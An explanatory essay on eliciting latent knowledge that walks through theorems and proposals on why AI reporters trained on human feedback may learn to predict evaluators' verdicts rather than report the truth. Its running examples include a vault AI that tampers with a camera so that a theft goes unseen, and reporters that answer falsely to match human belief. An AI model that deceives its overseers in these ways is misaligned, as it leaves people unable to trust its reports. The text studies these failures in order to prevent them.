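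Filters remove valid rare cases in practice. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula, 2026) examines training data for robots that must detect workers on construction sites. A filter meant to remove unreliable estimates of body position kept images of kneeling or bending workers only 0.26 to 0.66 times as often as other images. The researchers could not establish this from the filter's own position estimates, because errors in them could also make other workers appear to be kneeling, so they had to use other clues, such as the shape of the box around each worker. An audit of a reporter's training data would similarly need evidence from outside the reporter.

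Removing suspect labels does not always improve even ordinary accuracy. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) describes removing 1,841 suspected errors, 3.75% of the training set, from a collection of texts labelled by emotion. The classifier's score fell slightly, from 0.9353 to 0.9320. Many of the suspected errors were labelled as sarcastic or neutral, categories that are hard to tell apart. *Oolong* (2025), a test of how well models reason over long texts, left out items that two models both got wrong. Many of these were clearly mislabelled, but most of the rest were just difficult.

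An operator could make rare cases easier to recognise by repeating each attack in many variations, since the difficulty Feldman describes is greatest when a subgroup has only one example. This works only for attacks that people can devise. Christiano and colleagues would also use labellers who are likely to make different mistakes, along with a small amount of extremely careful data. They would train some reporters on cautious labels and others on labels chosen to be as hard as possible for a bad reporter, then treat a plan as problematic if any reporter indicates tampering. Developers would then not have to rely on a single rule to decide which surprising labels to keep.

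## Why feedback on answers alone cannot guarantee honesty

If people corrected every label error, the human simulator would no longer outperform the direct translator on the training data, but the two would still tie. Friedl and colleagues formalized this as a theorem in June 2026. If evaluators judge every training answer correctly but would make mistakes on other cases, a training strategy with no preference among equally capable agents may produce one that predicts the evaluators' verdicts. They also proved a more pessimistic result for evaluators who make mistakes during training too.

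### Adding decisions to a Bayes net

The proofs use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets whose arrows stand for causes. Each node is a decision made by an agent, a utility that scores the result, or a chance variable.

Consider an AI weather reporter that answers questions about a remote valley. Rain in the valley, Y, affects the reading X of a humidity sensor. The AI sees the reading and gives an answer D, and its utility U depends on whether D matches Y:

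Y → X → D → U, with a further arrow Y → U

The probability table for D is the agent's policy, which gives its answer for each reading.

A variable is observable if the developers can see it and latent if they cannot. Here the reading and the answer are observable, but rain in the valley, Y, is latent, so the developers cannot reward the AI for matching it. They need an evaluator, whose best guess about Y adds a node, E, to the diagram. The AI earns 1 if its answer, D, equals E and 0 otherwise.

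A shift σ replaces some of the tables. For example, a dry season makes rain less likely, and a stuck sensor removes the effect of rain on its reading. Friedl and colleagues treat an agent as a rule that supplies a policy for each shift. An agent is robustly capable on a set of shifts S if its policy for each shift in S earns the highest possible expected utility under that shift.

They distinguish the true diagram from the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong. If the agent observes o and answers y to a question about Y, the answer is

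truthful if Y = y

honest if P_agent(Y = y | o) ≥ P_agent(Y = y′ | o) for every other value y′

Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, an AI that gives sunshine a probability of 60%, rain 20% and fog 20% is honest if it answers that the sun is shining. They define honesty for plain assertions because language models mostly make assertions when they talk to people. The definition is lenient for some purposes. An AI that was 51% sure the diamond was in the vault could honestly say it was there, though the owner would probably want to know about the 49% chance that it wasn't.

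An honest answer can be false because whoever gives it has bad information or a bad model of the world. Friedl and colleagues illustrate both with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and makes a wrong call when they are mistaken. Another has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes that someone has bribed them, and so overrules a correct report.

### When honest answers are also true

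Theorem 4.1 gives conditions that exclude both kinds of mistake. Suppose that every observation o that can occur settles the answer, so that P_true(Y = y | o) = 1 for some value y. Then there is a limit δ\* > 0 such that

regret < δ\* under every shift ⟹ P_agent(Y = y | o) > 1/2

Regret is the expected utility an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. The shifts include setting a variable to a certain value and choosing at random between several such changes. If an agent's regret is below the limit, its best guess is always the truth, so its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones.

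The proof builds on *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which showed that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Richens and Everitt recover this model by finding where the agent's decisions change. Suppose the weather reporter has no sensor and earns a point for each correct answer. Developers tell it that they will leave the weather alone with probability q and otherwise seed the clouds, which guarantees rain. As q falls, the best answer changes from "dry" to "rain" when the total chance of rain reaches one half. If the reporter switches at q = 0.625, its answers imply a 20% chance of natural rain, because 0.625 × 0.2 + 0.375 = 0.5. Richens and Everitt use many such mixtures to work out the whole causal diagram. When the agent's regret is small, the error in the recovered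 model grows in proportion to that regret.

Friedl and colleagues then multiply the agent's probabilities together to get the probability of Y and o occurring together, and divide by the probability of o. The error is still at most a constant times the regret δ:

P_agent(y | o) = P_true(y | o) + O(δ)

The true value has probability 1 in the true diagram, so once the error is below one half, the agent must consider that value more likely than all the others combined.

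However, the constant may be large. The proof divides by the probability of an observation, which magnifies any error when the observation is rare. It therefore requires much lower regret for an observation that occurs once in a million cases than for a common one, so the guarantee is hardest to obtain for strange and rare attacks.

Good performance on a narrow task doesn't show that an agent has an accurate model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that maximizes only its immediate reward can be optimal without learning the probabilities of its actions' outcomes.

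Theorem 4.1 is about what a capable agent believes, and the agent may still say something else. But if developers could reward true answers, they would also be rewarding honesty, even in agents with poor information. If an infallible video review checks every call after the match, a referee who wants to be right does best by making the call they believe is correct.

Economists have ways to reward people for revealing private information without such a check. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for instance, the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. Friedl and colleagues explain that this does not solve ELK, because an auction takes the bidder's goals as given and has to hand over the object each time. ELK requires training that shapes an agent's goals so that it answers honestly even when no reward depends on the answer.

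### Two goals that fit the same training

The main example is an AI trained to predict whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. The training set contains only ordinary code, which the engineer always labels accurately. After training, people use the AI on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find, such as a login routine that works except that it lets anyone in on 29 February.

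The AI could have learned either of two goals:

U = 1 if D is the most probable value of Y given what the AI observes, and 0 otherwise

Ũ = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise

On ordinary code, the same answers are optimal for both goals. For the login routine, the answer "incorrect" scores 1 under U and 0 under Ũ, and "correct" scores the reverse.

Training is ambiguous between the intended goal U and another goal Ũ if both have the same optimal policies under every shift in S. The goals diverge substantially if, under some shift outside S, every optimal policy for Ũ does very badly by U. Lemma 1 states that if both conditions hold, and training may output any agent that is robustly capable on S, then it may output one that pursues Ũ after training. This failure, in which the agent remains competent but pursues the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralisation.

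The proof constructs such an agent, which has an accurate model of the world and pursues Ũ optimally under every shift, inside or outside S. Within S, its policies are also optimal for U, so it is robustly capable and training may produce it. Under the shift where U and Ũ diverge, it performs very badly as measured by U.

Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to evaluators. If

- E is correct under every shift in S,
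- E is wrong under some shift outside S, and
- the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on S,

then the strategy may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. "Evaluation simulator" is a broader name for the human simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person. For example, it could be an automated set of tests, and the AI might learn to predict whether code passes them instead of whether it works.

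More careful labels would not change the result, because the labels are already perfect.

### When the evaluator makes mistakes in training

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes. A mistake is learnable if, for something the agent observes under a training shift, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth:

argmax P_true(E = y | o) ≠ argmax P_true(Y = y | o)

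where argmax picks the value of y with the highest probability. The theorem states that every robustly capable agent is then dishonest, and is an evaluation simulator.

Suppose the engineer mislabels 2% of faulty programs at random. The most probable label for a faulty program is still "incorrect", so answering honestly still maximises expected reward. Now suppose the engineer also misses 90% of faults in how programs handle dates, and that the AI can recognise these faults. For such a program, answering "correct" earns an average reward of 0.9 and answering "incorrect" earns 0.1, so an optimal agent must answer "correct". By Theorem 4.1, a sufficiently capable agent believes the program is faulty, so its answer is dishonest.

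If the engineer missed only 40% of date faults, the honest answer would earn 0.6 and still be the better choice. For yes-or-no questions with a definite answer, a dishonest answer earns more only if the evaluator is wrong more than half the time in some situation the AI can recognise. A lower error rate can still distort reports given as probabilities. If the loss is the surprisal of the label and the engineer misses 40% of date faults, the AI minimises its expected loss by reporting a 60% chance that the program is faulty, even when it is certain of the fault.

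The word "every" in the theorem also needs qualification, because robust capability on S constrains only what an agent does within S. An agent could be optimal in training by dishonestly copying the engineer's mistakes about dates, yet answer honestly about all the subtle faults that never appeared in training, which are the cases that worry people most. The proof does not exclude this agent, which resembles a direct translator that has memorised some wrong labels as exceptions.

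The argument also makes the demanding assumption that the agent is exactly optimal. If one training program in 10,000 has a date fault, an agent that is always honest scores only 0.00008 points less per answer than the simulator, and a modest bias towards honesty could outweigh that difference.

Finally, the proof uses Theorem 4.1 to establish what the agent believes, so it also needs that theorem's conditions. An agent that was capable only on the training cases might share the engineer's blind spot about dates, and it would then honestly give the same wrong answer.

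### What the impossibility result leaves open

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between two agents, which Friedl and colleagues define as meaning that, for all the developers know, it may output either. A strategy that always produced honest agents would still count as indifferent if the developers could not know this. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not give the probability that training will fail.

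Given indifference, the conclusion follows almost immediately, much as it does from the formula for training loss. The theorem is most useful as a test for proposed solutions. Anyone who claims that a strategy will produce an honest agent should be able to identify which of the theorem's conditions the strategy does not meet.

Inductive bias is one way that training could still produce an honest reporter. Any real training algorithm favours some reporters over others that fit the feedback equally well, but developers would need a reason to think that this bias favours honesty, or a penalty that makes it do so.

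Another option is to use the agent's internal states. In the theorem, the reward depends only on variables the developers can observe, such as the answer. Two agents that give identical answers may compute them differently, and a training signal that depends on the computation could distinguish between them. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods, which researchers use to work out what a network's internal activity represents.

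Developers can also change the training cases. The theorem requires some shift outside S on which the evaluator is wrong, so it would not apply to an evaluator who was right everywhere. An operator who labels their own attacks moves some of the difficult cases into S, but only those that a person can devise.

The other assumptions matter less for Theorem 5.2. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables, which excludes ontology mismatch. This makes the impossibility result more worrying, because it holds even when the agent's variables don't need translating into the developers' variables. But it also means the definition of honesty does not cover an agent with no variable for the diamond.

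Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also depend on conditions from Richens and Everitt. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, and the agent's decision must not affect its utility by changing that environment. The SmartVault breaks the second condition in use because the owner accepts or rejects plans based on the reporter's answers. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to such cases because the condition mainly simplifies their proofs. Their result also has rare exceptions. For example, a variable that changes the spread of an outcome but not its average might have no effect on the agent's decisions. Theorem 5.2 needs none of these conditions because its proof constructs the misleading agent directly.

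### How much past behaviour reveals

Testing an agent before using it does not solve the problem, because tests also record only behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far an observer can predict an agent's decisions in a new environment from its behaviour in a familiar one. They assume that the observer knows the agent's goal and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the familiar environment.

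In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and patients' blood pressure can take two values. People then consider using the AI for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one of these values. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that fit the original data equally well:

| | Treatment 0 succeeds | Treatment 1 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
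| Original patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, under model A | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, under model B | 80% | 40% |

An AI with model A will choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and one with model B will choose treatment 0. Nothing in the AI's past behaviour shows which model it has.

The data only partly determine how well each treatment works for patients on the drug. Of all patients, 40% already have the blood pressure that the drug produces. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half, but nobody knows how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure changed. For patients on the drug, the AI's model could predict a success rate anywhere from 40% to 100% for treatment 1 and from 20% to 80% for treatment 0. These ranges overlap, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

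The same calculation shows how common the new condition must have been in the old data. Let p be the proportion of the original patients who already had the relevant blood pressure. In the most favourable case, one treatment always works for them and the other always fails. The better treatment succeeds for at least a proportion p of patients on the drug, and the worse one for at most 1 − p. The observer can rule out the worse treatment only if p is more than one half. If undetectable tampering never occurred in training, then p = 0 and the data impose no limits at all. This standard is very cautious because it allows any model of the world that fits the data, however contrived. Further assumptions about how the world works, or observations of the AI in several different environments, would narrow the ranges.

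Prediction becomes harder if the observer does not know the agent's goal either. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical AI that pursues its own idea of health instead of the measured outcome. If the two agree in at least 90% of the cases where the measured outcome is good, the observer can still set limits on the AI's preference between treatments, but wider ones. In the worst case, the AI could consider treatment 1 worse than treatment 0 by 64 percentage points, compared with 40 when its goal is known. With no assumption about how the goals are related, the observer can infer nothing about the AI's choice from its past behaviour.

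Theorem 5.2 covers the opposite problem, since the agent in its proof has an accurate model of the world and only its goal is in doubt. An agent that does well in testing may therefore still have a mistaken model, an unwanted goal, or both.

### Attempts to steer what training leaves undecided

The closest thing to a published reply is the July 2026 work on Scientist AI by Bengio and colleagues, including Ward, who also co-authored the impossibility theorem. They discuss ELK in general rather than the theorem itself. Training never rewards their predictor for agreeing with an evaluator, so D = E is not its training objective. The predictor must also put some of its reasoning into words, using statements that the Explainer proposes, and training penalises an explanation whose probabilities do not support its conclusion.

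This lets people inspect some of the computation, which feedback on answers alone does not. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it only partly addresses ELK, because the network could have beliefs that never appear as statements. The reasoning behind Lemma 1 also applies to the learned meaning of "X is true" if two meanings lead to equally good predictions on all the training data.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* uses only feedback on answers, but from evaluators of varying quality. During training, the model learns how good each evaluator is and what that evaluator would approve. After training, people ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. The hope is that the model will learn how verdicts improve with better oversight and extrapolate to an evaluator who knows everything the model knows.

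In the code example, training might include labels from a novice, an experienced engineer and a team of experts. A model that extrapolated as intended would report the fault in the login routine even if all of them had missed it. Another model could take "ideal" to mean the team of experts. Both models would match every training label, so Theorem 5.2 still applies unless the model's inductive bias favours the intended extrapolation. This seems more plausible when a model has seen verdicts improve several times than when it has seen only one evaluator, but the labels cannot guarantee it.

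Experiments so far give little reason to rely on inductive bias alone. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to test methods for steering models on tasks that people cannot supervise. Some of these methods train on easy cases and rely on the model to generalise to hard ones, as in the code example. Others use no human labels. The researchers also tried ensembles, which combine several models, and mixtures of the two approaches. These sometimes worked better, but no method reliably did well on all three challenges. The datasets are stress tests, so the results do not show how often such methods would fail in ordinary use.

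## Penalties on the reporter's size, computation and inputs

Theorem 5.2 does not apply to a training strategy that developers know will favour honest reporters over others that answer equally well. One way to create such a preference is to penalise features of how a reporter works out its answers, as well as wrong answers. Christiano and colleagues examined four penalties of this kind. Training multiplies the penalty by λ and adds it to the answer loss, as in the earlier calculation for label errors. If the labels contain no errors, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same answer loss, so the difference between their totals depends only on the penalties:

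total(translator) − total(simulator) = λ × [penalty(translator) − penalty(simulator)]

For any positive λ, training then favors whichever of these two reporters has the lower penalty. The difficulty is finding a penalty that is higher for the simulator regardless of the predictor.

### Complexity

A simulator has to contain a description of how people think, including their concepts, the relationships between them and a way of drawing inferences. It also needs a way to extract the video from the predictor. A translator needs only a rule for recognising each human concept in the predictor. One might therefore expect the translator to be simpler, and a penalty on complexity to favour it.

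The pseudocode by Christiano and colleagues measures complexity by adding up the squares of the reporter's parameters:

penalty = θ₁² + θ₂² + θ₃² + …

Machine learning engineers already use this penalty, known as weight decay, to stop networks from fitting accidental features of their training data. It is a crude measure, but Christiano and colleagues expect better measures to have the same weakness.

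Developers could favour the translator by training a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator would then need to translate only a few concepts. The simulator would still need most of its model of people, because what a person concludes about the diamond depends on what they believe about thieves, cameras and much else. Even one trustworthy reporter of this kind would be useful, because developers could require a general reporter's answers to match its answers.

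But, as in the Game of Life, the dictionary grows as the predictor's variables get further from human concepts, while the simulator stays the same size. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor tracks solid bodies, the translator needs a rule for which bodies are people. If it tracks molecules, the translator also needs a rule for which molecules make up a body, and atoms and fields would add more layers. Eventually, the rules for this one question could take longer to describe than everything people believe. Christiano and colleagues concede that physics does not have endless layers, but they think other mismatches could have the same effect. They add that the internals of existing networks already look complicated enough to make translation complex.

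*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gives a reason to expect the simulator to be compact. The AI's model and a translation into human terms together largely determine what people believe, so the translation also indirectly describes human beliefs. But people may have formed those beliefs by looking for simple ideas that predict everyday experience well. A direct description of the beliefs would then be close to the shortest possible, and there is no particular reason to expect the indirect one to be as short. This argument is weaker for real people, who also believe many things that are neither simple nor predictive.

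A translator could be very large and still be tiny compared with the predictor, so it need not be too large to learn. But if a simulator is smaller than the translator, penalising complexity is worse than doing nothing, because it pushes training towards the simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

### Computation time

The penalty on computation time is the time the reporter takes to answer, which the pseudocode measures with a clock. In practice, developers would calculate this time from the network's design, because gradient descent requires a quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters. The reporter would also need some control over how long it computes.

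The translator can use inferences the predictor has already made, while the simulator has to run inference in the human Bayes net from scratch, even to answer a simple question. For example, when the operator hacks the camera through vulnerability number 9, the predictor has already identified the attack, so the translator can just read the relevant variables. A simulator may have to check all hundred vulnerabilities that people know about.

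Translation would also be slow if the predictor were large enough. With 10¹³ variables, answering almost any question might require consulting a great many of them. But the time penalty has an advantage over the complexity penalty. The human model has a fixed size, so the translator saves a fixed number of bits by not having to describe human reasoning. The translator can save as much computation as a simulator uses for inference, and a simulator that does its best will use more computation as more becomes available.

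This helps only if the training cases require difficult inferences. An encrypted message would be difficult for the simulator, but the predictor probably cannot decrypt it either, so that case gives the translator no advantage. Developers need cases that the predictor has solved, that a simulator could solve only with a lot of computation, and that somebody can label correctly. Translation must also save more time than any other change to the simulator would.

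Christiano and colleagues do not know how to build such a dataset, but they cannot rule one out. They found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

### How the preferred reporter changes as the predictor grows

A hypothetical example shows both effects. Suppose the translator's dictionary takes one bit for every 1,000 variables in the predictor, and the translator uses one operation for every 100 variables to answer a question. The simulator takes a million bits and uses a billion operations, regardless of the predictor's size.

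| Variables in the predictor | Translator's size | Simulator's size | Translator's operations | Simulator's operations | Complexity penalty favours | Time penalty favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100,000 bits | 1 million bits | 1 million | 1 billion | Translator | Translator |
| 10 billion | 10 million bits | 1 million bits | 100 million | 1 billion | Simulator | Translator |
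| 1 trillion | 1 billion bits | 1 million bits | 10 billion | 1 billion | Simulator | Simulator |

The complexity penalty starts to favour the simulator at a billion variables, and the time penalty at 100 billion. If a reporter for a single question needed a dictionary only one hundredth as long, the complexity threshold would rise to 100 billion, but the penalty would still favour the simulator at larger sizes. But if harder training cases forced the simulator to use one operation for every ten variables, the translator would be ten times faster at every size.

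The translator is smaller than the simulator when the predictor is small, so developers might start with a translator and try to keep it as the predictor grows. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to several versions of this idea in its contest for new approaches to ELK. Developers would train a series of gradually larger predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalise only the difference between one reporter and the next. In the constructed example, growing the predictor from 10 billion to 10.1 billion variables would add 100,000 bits to the translator's dictionary. Replacing the translator with a simulator would take a million bits, so training would keep the translator even though the simulator is now the smaller reporter.

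This could fail if the predictor acquired a completely new way of making predictions. In the Game of Life, for example, a predictor that had tracked whole objects might start to simulate cells as well and average the two forecasts. Even if the new method had little influence at first, an honest reporter would need a new dictionary for it. If that took 10 million bits, adding a simulator for the new method would take fewer bits. The resulting reporter might answer honestly or simulate a person depending on how the predictor happened to represent the relevant fact.

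The predictor might have learned to translate between the two methods, in which case the reporter could use that translation. But the Alignment Research Center is concerned with cases in which translation is more complex than either method of prediction. In those cases, the predictor might improve more by using the bits that translation would take up to refine the new method, until that method replaced the old one.

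### Variables that the predictor computes late

The simulator needs the predicted video, which is the last thing the predictor computes. The translator needs variables for things such as the thief and the diamond, which the predictor computes on the way to the video. The third penalty therefore charges the reporter for using "downstream" variables, meaning those that come late in the predictor's computation:

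penalty = computation needed to reach the variables the reporter reads + the reporter's own computation

Without the second term, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and work out everything else itself at no cost.

The pseudocode combines both terms by making the reporter repeat the predictor's computation. When the predictor cannot determine what will happen, it uses random numbers to pick one possible course of events. The reporter receives those random numbers, the first part of the video and the actions, but not the predictor's finished account of what happens. It has to recompute any variable it uses, and the time this takes counts towards its penalty.

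Suppose that the predictor works through an hour of events in order, and each minute takes one unit of computation. Suppose also that a thief takes the diamond in minute 10 and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, which rips in minute 50. The translator can report the theft after 10 units. The simulator needs 50 because it cannot determine that people will discover the theft until it reaches the rip.

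Christiano and colleagues show that this penalty can fail, using an example with a more careful thief. In minute 5, the thief fixes the camera so that it will always show the diamond. In minute 20, the thief steals the diamond, but only if nobody will be able to tell. Five units of computation are not enough to determine whether the theft will happen, but they are enough to predict that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that predicts people's answers can therefore stop there, while the translator has to continue to minute 20.

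Training could reward this shortcut even if every label were correct. Suppose somebody rigs the camera but then fails to open the vault. People will correctly believe that the diamond is safe. A reporter could therefore save computation by stopping once it found an argument that either the diamond will be there or people will think it is. Looking for such arguments also takes computation, but the reporter would still save some overall if each further step of the predictor took enough.

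This reporter looks for arguments about the diamond itself as well as arguments about people's beliefs, so it is not a pure human simulator. It answers falsely when it finds an argument about beliefs first. The penalty has therefore changed the reporter, but the reporter still misses the careful thief.

### Showing the reporter less of the predictor

Several prize entries used other ways to limit what the reporter could read. Some penalised it for using more activations, which are the values computed inside the predictor's network. Others trained a separate model to reconstruct the video from the activations the reporter used, and penalised the reporter if the reconstruction succeeded. The Alignment Research Center found that the careful thief, or a close variant, defeats both penalties if the reporter can choose what to read for each case. In some cases, the reporter needs fewer activations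 to work out what people will believe than to work out what is true, and those activations may reveal too little of the video to incur the second penalty.

Developers could instead restrict the reporter to a fixed set of activations for each question. This works if the predictor always stores the diamond's location in the same place. But a predictor might keep a list of claims in an internal language, adding claims as it infers them. The claim about the diamond could then be anywhere in the list, and a reporter that reads only a few fixed positions would usually miss it.

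Another proposal gives each of many reporters a random selection of activations, in the hope that some selections will allow translation but not simulation. This is difficult if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation. Suppose translation needs 1,000 particular activations, simulation needs three others, and each selection includes any given activation with a probability of 99.9%. About 37% of selections allow translation, but only about one selection in 900 allows translation but not simulation. Changing the 99.9% probability hardly improves these odds. Developers could train several thousand reporters and expect a few honest ones, but if translation needed a million activations, they would have to train several million reporters.

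Other entries have another model compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed state should contain enough information to answer a set of questions but not enough to reconstruct the video. But the compressor can simulate a person itself, work out how likely that person would consider each possible set of answers, and store only what is needed to pick one. This takes less space than anything that would help a translator, because it leaves out everything that means nothing to people.

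The Alignment Research Center was unsure whether any compressor could do this efficiently, since the simplest method has to consider every possible world. It expected the best compressor in practice to resemble a translator in some places and a simulator in others. The objection is weaker than the careful thief because it depends on a suitable shortcut existing.

### Reporters that work with many predictors

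A direct translator is like a dictionary for one particular predictor. It might report a diamond whenever the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be nonsense if those variables meant something else. A human simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. The fourth penalty, on lack of specificity, increases with the number of predictors a reporter works with:

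penalty = log(number of predictors the reporter works with)

Developers cannot count these predictors directly, so the pseudocode measures how easy it is to find a simpler one. For any predictor θ, let

L(θ) = how implausible people find the reporter's answers when it uses θ + complexity of θ

The program searches for the predictor with the lowest L and calls it θ_alt. The full penalty, which also includes the reporter's complexity, is then

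penalty = L(θ_real) − L(θ_alt) + complexity of the reporter

If the reporter is a simulator, θ_alt can be much simpler than the real predictor, so the penalty is large. If the reporter is a translator, θ_alt has to reproduce much of the real predictor's structure for the translation to keep working, so the penalty is smaller.

Christiano and colleagues justify this by saying that the translator's parameters can do "double duty". A dictionary between the human model and the AI's model also contains a lot of information about the AI's model, so the predictor takes fewer bits to describe once the dictionary is given. If this saves enough bits, the predictor and translator together are shorter to describe than the predictor and simulator, even if the translator alone is longer than the simulator.

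In another constructed example, the translator takes 50,000 bits and the simulator takes 10,000. The first predictor takes a million bits, and the translator saves 45,000 bits in describing it, while the simulator saves 1,000. The second predictor takes only 20,000 bits, so no reporter can save more than that.

| Reporter | Total with the million-bit predictor | Total with the 20,000-bit predictor |
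|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1,000,000 + 50,000 − 45,000 = 1,005,000 | At least 20,000 + 50,000 − 20,000 = 50,000 |
| Human simulator | 1,000,000 + 10,000 − 1,000 = 1,009,000 | At most 20,000 + 10,000 = 30,000 |
| Simulator that memorises the predictor | 1,000,000 + 1,010,000 − 1,000,000 = 1,010,000 | 20,000 + 30,000 − 20,000 = 30,000 |

The penalty favours the translator with the first predictor and a simulator with the second. The last row is Christiano and colleagues' counterexample, a reporter that contains a copy of the predictor's description. Before each answer, it checks a random part of the actual predictor against the copy, and it gives nonsense if they differ. It therefore works with only one predictor, which is the best possible score for specificity, and the checks take little computation. The main penalty is for memorising the predictor, and it is small if the predictor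 has a short description.

A predictor can have a short description and still contain a huge number of variables. The same few laws could apply to every atom, just as the same rules apply to every cell in the Game of Life. The number of variables can make the translator long and slow, while the short description makes memorisation easy. A single predictor of this kind could make the complexity, time and specificity penalties all fail.

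A realistic predictor would also have to describe how the world starts out, including the people in it, which could make it hard to memorise. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, but they don't consider the question completely settled.

The table also suggests why they say specificity and complexity must have equal weight. Memorising a bit of the predictor adds one bit to the reporter's complexity and earns it one bit of credit for specificity, so the reporter gains nothing. If specificity counted twice as much, each memorised bit would bring a net gain of one bit, and the penalty would reward reporters for memorising the predictor. If specificity counted less than complexity, the translator would lose some of the credit for its dictionary.

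The search for an alternative predictor can also go wrong if people judge only whether individual answers look plausible. The simplest alternative may then be a predictor that is certain nothing interesting will ever happen. People would therefore have to judge probabilities as well, such as how likely a theft is if somebody opens the vault. The reporter could also reduce its penalty by making a simpler predictor too hard to find. Christiano and colleagues suggest measuring how much the reporter simplifies each step of the predictor's training, rather than searching for a complete alternative.

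To discourage the memorising simulator, two prize entries proposed also penalising reporters that developers could easily alter to work with many predictors. Developers could alter the memorising simulator this way by deleting its check. The Alignment Research Center replied that training might produce a version so obfuscated that removing the check is as hard as learning a new simulator from scratch. This version could still be simpler than the translator. It is less clear why training would find it, although a penalty on easily altered reporters would favour it.

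The specificity penalty resembles a remedy of Christiano's that is examined in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. That remedy was meant to offset the complexity of honest answering by using it to narrow down the possible models of people. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* explains why this may not be enough when the AI and people use different concepts. The honest model has to specify a translation and the dishonest one a human model, and people's beliefs may narrow down the human model more than they narrow down the translation.

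### Getting a translator out of a bad reporter

Even if the penalties cannot make an honest reporter the best one, they might force the best one to contain a translator. The reporter that the careful thief fools may be an example. It answers quickly by searching for arguments about the diamond as well as arguments about what people will believe. To find arguments about the diamond, it may need to identify which parts of the predictor represent the diamond.

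If developers knew every shortcut a bad reporter would use, they could supply those shortcuts and search for a translator that, combined with them, scored as well as possible on the answers and the penalty. This search would not select a human simulator if translation was part of the best strategy. After training, developers would use the translator without the shortcuts.

In general, nobody will know the shortcuts in advance, because they depend on the predictor, the training data and how people reason. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose finding them with imitative generalisation, the method used earlier to find the beliefs that predict best. A person with AI assistants would try to answer the training questions with the lowest total loss, including the penalty. The method would search for the information that most helped this person, which might include a dictionary for the predictor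 and some shortcuts. The same person would then use that information to answer questions accurately, without trying to reduce the penalty.

For this to work, imitative generalisation has to be at least as good as gradient descent at finding tricks for scoring well. Human judgement about which tricks are plausible might make the search easier. But the information has to be in a form people can use, and putting it in that form could take more resources than building it directly into a network.

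Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to use knowledge of translation. They are most optimistic about combining the penalties on time and late variables with checks that answers to different inputs are consistent. They would regard success as solving the hardest part of the problem, which is finding any training task for which translation is useful. Developers would then know that a translator existed, but they would still have to separate it from the other tricks.

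### Explanations and combinations

Christiano and colleagues were most excited about the less developed idea of examining why a reporter's answers make sense together. A translator's answers do so because the predictor represents a coherent world, while a simulator's do so largely because it searches for a story that people would find coherent. Developers might be able to favour the translator by penalising long explanations of this coherence, although nobody had defined "explanation" precisely enough to do so. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a related strategy of finding the normal reason why a diamond appears in the predicted video, then testing whether that reason still applies to a new plan.

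In practice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties as well as different labels, and would reject a plan if any one reporter gave a warning. At least one combination would penalise the use of late variables. Others would penalise complexity, computation time and lack of specificity together, with varying weights on complexity and time. A penalty that accidentally favoured the simulator would then spoil only the reporters trained with it. But if training rewarded reporters for giving warnings, or for disagreeing with one another, a warning would no longer be good evidence of tampering.

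Each additional reporter also adds false alarms. If 100 reporters each wrongly reject 1% of safe plans, and their mistakes are independent, the owner will reject about 63% of safe plans. Adding reporters is therefore worthwhile only if the new penalties have a reasonable chance of producing a direct translator.

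## Testing the reporter across inputs, on altered situations and through other models

Besides penalising a reporter's size, speed and inputs, developers could run the same predictor on many inputs and look for patterns in the reporter's answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two cases with nearly identical actions and videos, where tampering is obvious in one but not in the other. If the reporter describes tampering only in the obvious case, it may be predicting what people would notice.

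Christiano and colleagues hoped that such checks would make simulation harder. A human simulator handles each input separately and gives the answer that people would find most convincing. To look consistent, it would also have to take into account its answers on other inputs, without information about which ones the developers will compare. They liken this to a result in complexity theory about provers who cannot communicate. Detectives use a similar idea when they question two suspects separately. Each suspect can invent convincing answers, but the two sets of answers also have to fit together, whatever the detectives ask. If there are enough possible questions, telling the truth may take the least work.

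### A correlation produced by human inference

Suppose a robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. The vault normally has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. But some plans have a feature X, which looks harmless but helps with the tampering. For example, a plan might repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt nearby locations. The predictor has learned this effect and assigns tampering a 49% probability when X is present. People can see that a plan has X but still put the probability of tampering at 1%. The chance of stopping the robber remains 1%, and both the predictor and people treat stopping the robber as independent of tampering.

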